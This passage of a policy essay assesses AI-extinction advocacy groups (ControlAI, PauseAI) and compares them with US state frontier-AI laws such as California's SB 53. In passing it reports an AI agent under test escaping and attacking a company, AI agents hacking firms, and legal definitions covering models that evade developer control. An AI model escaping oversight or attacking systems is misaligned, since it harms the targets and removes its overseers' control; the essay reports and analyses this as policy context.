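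| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 9 |

ControlAI comes second only if its total includes peers and members of the devolved assemblies, whereas the Big Ask and People's Pledge figures cover MPs alone. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, which is the same as Zero Hour's rate and less than half the People's Pledge's. It also didn't clearly recruit more signatories per staff member. With three people working for 16 months, it recruited about 31 signatories per person per year, while Zero Hour, with one or two people on parliamentary work, recruited between 22 and 45.

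This is still a respectable result, because the other campaigns started with advantages that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chairman and 61 percent of the public in favour of a referendum when it started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts, and most legislators knew nothing about its subject. A group that leads with extinction can evidently recruit about as fast as well-known campaigns on much more familiar subjects.

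The novelty of the subject may have helped ControlAI, though the assessors treat it only as a handicap. MPs who signed defied no settled party position on superintelligence and were unlikely to anger any large group of voters. By contrast, the 81 Conservative MPs who voted for a referendum on Europe in October 2011 defied their party's instructions. The assessors also rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment and the Big Ask slightly lower, because the Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. But ControlAI's signatories asked ministers only to keep a promise, so it isn't obvious that they risked more.

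The assessors are also not independent. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their figures for ControlAI come from its own report, its website and conversations with its staff, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism. Still, their recommendation to give ControlAI more money, as one of the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction, deserves much more caution than their counts.

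A smaller problem is their comparison with the councillors' pledge, which puts ControlAI's reach at 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians and the Palestine campaign's at 6.8 percent of councillors. The five chambers have about 1,700 members, so ControlAI's 125 signatories are closer to 7 percent, roughly the same share as the Palestine campaign's.

### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI has had access almost entirely to backbenchers, legislators who hold no government post. lgonza and a co-author searched ministers' disclosed meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

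The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week. ControlAI had no meetings there. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined.

These figures leave out a lot, because ministers don't have to disclose their advisers' meetings or informal conversations. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented a draft bill there. The assessors note that ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers while companies concentrated on ministers, so the two totals don't measure success at the same task.

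The gap in meetings doesn't show that ControlAI's candor about extinction reduced its access to ministers. If it had, ministers should have met plenty of non-profits that talk about jobs or children, but all non-industry groups together had only 28 meetings at the department. Companies get meetings because they can offer investment and data centres, which campaign groups can't. Measuring the effect of candor would require comparing ControlAI's meetings with those of a similar-sized group that moderated its message and tried equally hard to see ministers.

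### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The last step in ControlAI's method is parliamentary action. Its supporters held two debates in the House of Lords, on 8 and 29 January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, a speaker in the second debate recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment had proposed limits on embryo research before scientists could reach them, and suggested that Britain could do the same for superintelligence. By May, a Commons committee had also approved a debate for MPs.

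A debate obliges a minister to reply but doesn't change the law. The government's replies to peers' questions around this time were polite and noncommittal. In a written answer in November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd said that ministers must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that existing rules already covered AI. When Berger raised the subject in February, Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030.

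The first attempt to change the law was an amendment known as NC12. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help and tabled it in March 2026, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. He wanted to add it to a government bill on cybersecurity. The full text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed the government to give itself "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

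- Something had compromised one or more important computer networks.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to this.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and companies could have challenged some actions in the High Court. A separate report every six months would have had to cover the development of "superintelligent AI" as a possible cause of emergencies. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence.

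NC12 would have done less about superintelligence than this suggests. The emergency has to involve an AI system made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, that excludes a system that a company is still testing in private, and many people who fear superintelligence expect the trouble to start at that stage. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the clause.

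The Commons debated the cybersecurity bill on 16 June. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a page on Labour MP Valerie Vaz's website, lists the three proposals that MPs voted on. NC12 was not among them, and the bill then passed without it. Peers were still proposing changes in August, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments (2026), so a supporter in the Lords could revive the idea.

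Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further. He introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in Britain, and monitor and restrict the steps leading up to it. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

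*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, gives the bill's definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Sobel's speech, as the firm quotes it, was also about security. He described superintelligence as a rogue power inside Britain's data centres and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

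ControlAI talks less about extinction as it gets closer to legislation. Drafting may be part of the reason, since a court can more easily decide whether a system threatens national security than whether it might kill everyone. The bill is therefore a poor test of whether legislators would vote for a law that gives extinction risk as its reason. The 125 signatories haven't endorsed the bill, because the statement they signed asks only for regulation.

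The bill has very little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator without government support, and such bills rarely pass. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to back it because it didn't consider a ban the "right approach", though ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In July, ministers had already chosen to promote a "regulation for growth" bill instead, which a minister described to peers in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They have not yet delivered the milder regulation that the signatories requested.

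In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published in the American outlet Townhall, Raus (2026) attacked Sobel's bill and a similar proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders. He argued that nobody can say when an AI system has become superintelligent, that a ban would stop all improvement of AI models, and that China would ignore it. Sobel's bill does define superintelligence, but Raus has identified a real difficulty, because an inspector would have to judge whether a system could overpower human authorities before anyone had let it try. ControlAI proposes restricting the precursors to superintelligence, and how much ordinary AI research that would stop depends on how broadly regulators define them.

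### Canada

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. That is about 11 a month, compared with a little over three a month for each of the British staff. The Canadian employee could use a pitch that colleagues had already tested on British legislators, which may explain some of the difference.

Miotti writes that this work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. He testified, as did Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. An invitation to testify is a stronger sign of access than a signature, because a committee has to give up some of its limited time. Bourgon testified even though MIRI had expected its bluntness to get it "uninvited" from such occasions, at least at first.

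The claim that ControlAI's briefings caused the hearings comes from ControlAI, and the committee could have had other reasons to take up AI. Miotti names only witnesses who share his concerns, so his account doesn't show how many sceptics the committee heard or what its members concluded.

ControlAI's work in Canada has also led to a new campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to lgonza and the co-author. The campaign could become a better test than the British statement, because any lawmaker who joined would be supporting the policy ControlAI actually wants. The two assessors don't say how many lawmakers, if any, have joined.

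### Whether these results are cheap

Debates, hearings and private members' bills take a legislature little effort, and governments can ignore all of them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that politicians often introduce such bills to raise awareness. ControlAI compares unfavourably with Friends of the Earth. Eighteen months after Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign began, the government announced a climate bill, which became law two years later. ControlAI's campaign was 21 months old when the government turned down Sobel's bill. lgonza and the co-author concede that the People's Pledge, which contributed to a change in Britain's constitution, achieved much more than ControlAI has so far.

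Miotti answers that awareness has to come first, because countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant when political conditions change, unless their leaders understand the danger. He writes that almost nobody was telling lawmakers about it when ControlAI started. On this view, a failed bill can still be useful if it makes more politicians think about superintelligence. By the same reasoning, the climate campaigners had an easier job because MPs already accepted that climate change was real.

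That is a reasonable defence of the first year or two, but it could excuse any number of failed bills. Miotti set a rough deadline in March, when he wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn the British campaign's momentum into "concrete policy change". By mid-September the closest result was the government's interest in narrower security measures, and ControlAI can't claim much credit even for that. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face, which gave ministers a reason to act whether or not anyone had briefed them about extinction.

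## PauseAI's protests and their effect on moderate groups

PauseAI's street protests carry much the same warning that ControlAI gives legislators in their offices. Its volunteers march, write to politicians and ask for meetings, all on very little money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and the global organisation provided all of it until mid-2026. In early 2026 the UK group's director, Joseph Miller, counted about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

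PauseAI may win support for itself and also change how people see more cautious groups. Sociologists call this influence on other groups the *radical flank effect*. If a blunt group makes a milder one look reasonable, candor could help the movement as a whole even when it hurts the blunt group.

### The marches

Miller and a fellow campaigner were the only people at the first PauseAI UK protest, which they held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). At the start of 2025, the group had still never drawn 50 people.

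Attendance jumped on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in King's Cross. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller says nobody could see the whole crowd from any one spot, so even the 300 is uncertain. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest to focus specifically on AI, a category that excludes the much larger campaigns against data centres.

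| Date | Protest in London | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's office | 2 |
| May 2024 | Science ministry | about 20 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest | a few dozen |
| February 2026 | King's Cross, with Pull the Plug | about 300 |
| November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | "hundreds" |

The figure for May 2024 comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), and the one for November 2026 from Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

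PauseAI UK has claimed that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. Attendance grew from 20 people in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. But Pull the Plug brought around half of the February marchers. If PauseAI's share was 150, the doubling time is nearly seven and a half months. If we instead start from the summer of 2025 and take "a few dozen" to mean 40, the doubling time is under three months for the full crowd and about four for PauseAI's share. Seven months is therefore possible, but the data also support several other figures.

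A protest in February 2025 also counts against the claim, because it fell well below the trend. Miller says he was busy and put far less work into organising it, and that turnout always follows the work put in. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the curve partly measures the organisers' effort rather than public concern. When a sympathetic critic pressed him, Miller agreed that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. He was claiming only that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

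The November march was the first real chance to check whether attendance was still doubling every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become about 710, or about 360 if PauseAI's own figure of 150 is the right starting point. The reported turnout of "hundreds" is consistent with both numbers and with no growth at all. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives no more precise figure.

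Marches of a similar size have taken place in San Francisco. In July 2026, protesters there walked to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, in the Hindustan Times, takes its count from the San Francisco Chronicle. *San Francisco*, on the German site rf-news, reports about 350 protesters and lists PauseAI among several organisers.

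Events seem to matter more than wording. Foot reports that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. AI agents had been in the news for hacking companies, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller said. PauseAI had been giving that message for three years, so its candor can't explain why so many people signed up then. The surge suggests that talk of extinction doesn't necessarily repel people once the news makes it believable.

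Signing up is easy, though. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, fewer than one in 20 of the new supporters marched in November, even if every marcher was a new supporter. Many of them presumably live far from London, but the gap between sign-ups and marchers is what one would expect from Social Change Lab's trial, in which extinction was the least effective argument for getting people to act.

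### Letters and meetings

PauseAI UK's best-known success with politicians was an open letter it published in August 2025, in which 63 British politicians accused Google of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that AI companies had made the year before. Time magazine, which broke the story, established that Google DeepMind had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the government's AI Security Institute test it. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, possibly in response, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

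Politicians could sign the Google letter, which complained that the company hadn't kept its word, without believing that AI threatens extinction or wanting a pause. Miller says PauseAI makes requests like this because they make AI somewhat safer and can increase the group's influence and credibility, and he gives the letter as an example. So a group that states extinction risk outright can make a moderate request without softening its message, much as ControlAI did when it asked British legislators to support regulation the government had already promised. The 63 signatures show that politicians will work with a group called PauseAI, but they are very weak evidence of how many would support a pause.

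The letter led to further contact with MPs. Several of its signatories spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise. The group sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches, and Miller believes that three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of the group's proposed amendments to the cybersecurity bill that ControlAI's supporters also tried to amend. Another, Ben Lake, did not table the amendment PauseAI offered him but kept answering its messages.

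Some of this access was more limited than it first sounded. PauseAI UK listed a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB 1047 among its achievements, and said it had helped to inform MPs and peers. When asked how many people had come, Miller said he thought two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

Stuart Russell and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, spoke at a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, Russell told members that the world was heading towards losing control of AI, and that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50 percent. Fournes asked them to support a pause.

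The members of the European Parliament who attended were friendly. Saskia Bricmont said momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development", Brando Benifei agreed that losing control was a real threat, and Ondřej Kolář thought "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace of development. None of the members whom PauseAI quotes used the word extinction, and the discussion moved on to jobs and autonomous weapons. The members had also chosen to come, and the account is by the hosts. The event is decent evidence that a group that states extinction risk openly can get a hearing in Brussels and bring an eminent scientist with it, but the members promised very little.

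PauseAI US lobbied more bluntly. In 2026 it held a conference in Washington, PauseCon, and arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. It told volunteers to be frank about their true concerns and to open with two requests: a global treaty halting frontier AI development and a public statement on extinction risk. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator. The Google letter, by contrast, made its modest request first.

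A MIRI employee who took part in a personal capacity was encouraged, but admitted that staffers are hard to read because it is their job to be polite. One group was due to meet a member of Congress, who was stuck in a vote and could only drop in briefly to say hello. Congressional offices routinely meet constituents, so a volunteer from the district gets a meeting more easily than a campaign group would. The number of meetings therefore shows that PauseAI US can organise people, but it is weak evidence that staffers like the message.

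Volunteers elsewhere have found persistence effective, mostly because so few other people are trying. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, emails politicians and sometimes meets them. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. Another Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first cold email and got a meeting. The politician's staffer told the volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI before, which fits ControlAI's theory that most politicians haven't heard the argument.

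### What the recruits care about

The same maths teacher estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. He sees a real risk that PauseAI will become a general anti-AI group. When someone raises data centres, the organisers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. They also keep extinction as the core message to politicians and journalists. His figure is one organiser's impression of a small chapter, but if it is roughly right, an open group's membership is a poor measure of how many people its message has persuaded.

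The February march in London had the same mixture. Transformer found marchers worried about water use, the theft of artists' work and the power of big technology companies. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, one with a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". Another marcher, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, didn't think today's models could cause a catastrophe but said his main fear was a future AI that turns people into paperclips. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk along the route, while other speakers covered other subjects, and one of those speeches hardly mentioned AI.

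PauseAI UK organised the November march without Pull the Plug, as far as press reports show, and extinction seems to have been more prominent. Anews reported that placards included "AI is an extinction threat", and all three protesters quoted by Yeni Safak gave extinction as a reason for coming. One of them apologised twice for sounding like science fiction, and Soares thinks this habit makes the belief look shameful. Three people are too few to show that the crowd had changed.

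PauseAI UK's strategy combines both approaches. The group presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI, and Miller values its name because it commits the group to a strong demand when there are short-term rewards for weakening it. But the strategy also describes job automation and killer robots as important in their own right and as "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. A technical AI safety researcher complained that the British group focuses less on extinction than the Australian one does. Another PauseAI organiser had tried the stepping-stone approach for about a year and given it up.

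Groups that campaign on present harms can also come to find the extinction risk useful. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* describes how an activist from one such group, Pull the Plug, interrupted a panel organised by a design-software company in London in September 2026. She began with people's fear on hearing of a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, then talked about drought and poverty.

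### Evidence for the radical flank effect

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He concluded that radical action had helped the moderate organisations, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). It is hard to tell from historical cases whether radical action causes support for moderates, because activists may turn radical when they see a moderate rival gaining support.

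*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that avoid this problem. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned the first group moderate or radical tactics and, separately, a moderate or radical demand. The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights, and the second, with 1,656, was about climate change. In the climate experiment, the radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at oil workers' cars.

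The table gives average support for the second group.

| First group's tactics | First group's demand | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second by about a quarter of a point in the animal rights experiment and by nearly four points in the climate one. Both effects are small, around 0.14 of a standard deviation. This means there is about a 54 percent chance that a random participant who read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who didn't. Willingness to attend an event or sign a petition for the second group also rose by about four points in the climate experiment, the only one that measured it. People seem to have judged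 the second group as less extreme by contrast and identified with it more.

A radical demand had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it greatly reduced support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design makes participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about one straight after the other. If weeks passed between the two, people might remember only that activists of this kind are unpleasant, and think worse of the moderates too.

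Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people, chosen to represent the British public, before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation. Chance alone would produce links this strong less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification), though these p-values don't measure how large the links are.

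This is useful because the protest was real, and the change appeared within about two weeks. But nobody assigned people at random to hear about the blockade. The United Nations climate summit took place the same month, and someone who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change generally. The study also isn't fully independent of the experiments, since Brent Simpson worked on both.

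Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, with 485 people in Britain, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, with 455 people in the United States, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found that extreme protests lowered support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a moderate group. Two studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that disruption alienated people from the activists but did no visible harm to the wider cause.

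News coverage of real protests may do some good even without a flank effect. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial in which 2,573 people each read one of 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests and 649 read none. The readers were slightly more likely to support environmental policies (by 3 percent from a baseline of 47) and slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

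### Whether PauseAI works as a radical flank

None of these studies involved AI groups, so applying them to PauseAI takes some guesswork. Radical tactics mattered most in the experiments, and PauseAI clearly doesn't use them. It rules out violence, and its American sister organisation tells volunteers to follow the law scrupulously. In 2024 PauseAI's leaders said they weren't considering even sit-ins, and one called the group's methods "very moderate", ReadWrite reported. In the moderate version of the climate experiment, activists organised peaceful marches and teach-ins, much as PauseAI does.

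That puts PauseAI in the third row of the table, with moderate tactics and a radical demand. Support for the second group was 0.22 and 1.8 points higher in that row than in the first, but differences this small could easily be chance. By my rough calculation, the climate result is compatible with anything from a loss of two points to a gain of more than five.

The public might not see a pause as radical. Ending fossil fuel use within a year would leave people without heating, but Miller told Foot that his request is easier than the climate movement's because it only asks companies not to build the next generation of AI and doesn't ask anyone to stop using energy. If voters agree with him, PauseAI's demand loses it less support than the groups in the experiments lost, but moderate groups also benefit less from the contrast.

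A flank effect also depends on people having heard of the moderate group. Friends of the Earth has been famous in Britain for decades, but few voters could name an AI safety organisation, so there may be no well-known moderate group that PauseAI could make look reasonable. The effect could be stronger among legislators, who do meet several of these groups, but the experiments and the M25 survey tested only members of the public. The experiments also didn't vary the reason a group gives for its demand. A group that warns of extinction and asks for annual reports might look more extreme than one that asks for a pause to protect jobs, but the experiments can't show which would help or hurt other groups more.

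Protesters who break the law are the most likely to serve as a radical flank. Earlier protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters ended in arrests and criminal charges, according to rf-news. If the radical flank effect works for AI at all, PauseAI is more likely to be the moderate group that benefits from such protests, as long as the public can tell the groups apart.

Advocacy groups may struggle to keep their reputations separate. PauseAI has told potential donors that PauseAI US takes a different approach, but one commenter replied that whatever either group does will reflect on the other as long as they share a name. Another objects to personal attacks by the founder of PauseAI US on social media and refuses to give money to either group. If people who follow these organisations closely blame one for the other's behaviour, voters who have barely heard of them could well do the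 same, and critics who link AI activists to violence have an incentive to encourage this.

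## What groups leading on near-term harms or security have achieved

Groups that lead with near-term harms or security have helped to pass laws, which MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI have not. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. None of the three laws stops a company from building anything, and supporters of California's law had already lost a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

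California's two bills make an unusually good comparison because State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both, and two of the three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, were the same. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill from the start and campaigns for it. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024 and the Secure AI Project in 2025.

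### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 required developers to guard against "critical harms". The June 2024 version, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), defined these without mentioning extinction. They included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted on its own in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same.

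The committee's staff described the danger more bluntly than the bill did. They opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that people could lose control of AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They also quoted the 2023 extinction statement and called the bill a strong framework for overseeing that danger. In August the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Fortune (2024). Nobody knows how many members read the analysis, but having the extinction argument in their papers didn't stop most of those voting from supporting the bill.

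Soares's summary of SB 1047 as a requirement to file annual reports leaves out most of the bill. Before training a model that needed more than $100 million of computing power, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have required the developer to hire outside auditors and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban fits a fear of extinction much better than the annual reports that Soares found fishy.

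The sponsors moderated their message. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that people could support the bill without believing in "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios", as reported in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. He pointed instead to hackers, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. He was emphasizing selectively, since the Center had published the extinction statement under its own name a year earlier. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said she wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power", though this may reflect different priorities rather than a moderated message.

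The bill's sponsors led with cyberattacks and weapons, but opponents still called it speculative, which is the criticism that stating extinction risk outright is supposed to invite. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks instead of real applications, and other prominent people in the industry dismissed the worries behind it as science fiction. The sponsors might have avoided this criticism if the Center had never published its statement, but then they would have been concealing their view.

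Wiener also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, and dropped a planned oversight division. The revised bill required developers to take "reasonable care", instead of the "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe demanded by the June version. Wiener said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Newsom.

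Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His stated reasons suggest that he objected much more to the bill's design than to its supporters' fears. They may not have been his real ones, since he was also under pressure from the industry and from members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

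### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 covers much the same harms as SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives its definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because an AI model does one of the following:

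- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item was not in SB 1047's list of critical harms. The legislature also named loss of control, alongside hacking and biological attacks, in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53, which succeeded, was therefore more explicit than SB 1047, which failed, about the danger that leads people to fear extinction. Its supporters had mostly asked for less rather than softened their warning, so the contrast between the two bills is better evidence about what advocates lose by asking for a lot than by being candid.

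Wiener conceded a great deal to opponents of SB 53, which the committee's staff described as "very light-touch." According to the staff, he dropped independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

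Large developers now have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of its risks. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and they may not punish whistleblowers. But the law doesn't set any standard for the plan, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

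The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first offence was a tenth of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or at least $10 million for any new model large enough to be covered.

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including unions, children's groups such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, and several groups concerned with extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI are not on the list. Anthropic also supported the bill, partly because it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company wrote that the duties would formalise what it and its main competitors already did, and argued that without a law, competition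 could tempt companies to disclose less.

Even groups that wanted changes to SB 53 talked about catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained, among other things, that the bill ignored small developers whose models might be capable of "catastrophic harm". This could have been a tactic for weakening the bill, but it suggests that by 2025 a business lobbyist in Sacramento could use such language without embarrassment.

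SB 53 had so many different supporters that it is hard to tell which of them were responsible for its success. If Newsom signed it because Anthropic and his own experts approved, the sponsors' choice of words may have mattered very little. The Center for AI Safety called the bill a "weaker sequel" in its newsletter issue *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*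 reports that New York now defines catastrophic risk as California does, including loss of control. The final version also cut the maximum fines, originally $10 million and $30 million for repeat offences, by at least nine-tenths.

Illinois's SB 315 builds on the Californian and New York laws and adds a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary by the software company Airia. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The state's Republican senators described it neutrally in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The votes are the best evidence for the moderates' claim that modest laws can avoid a partisan fight.

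| Bill | Outcome | Independent audit | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
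| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties and dates for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

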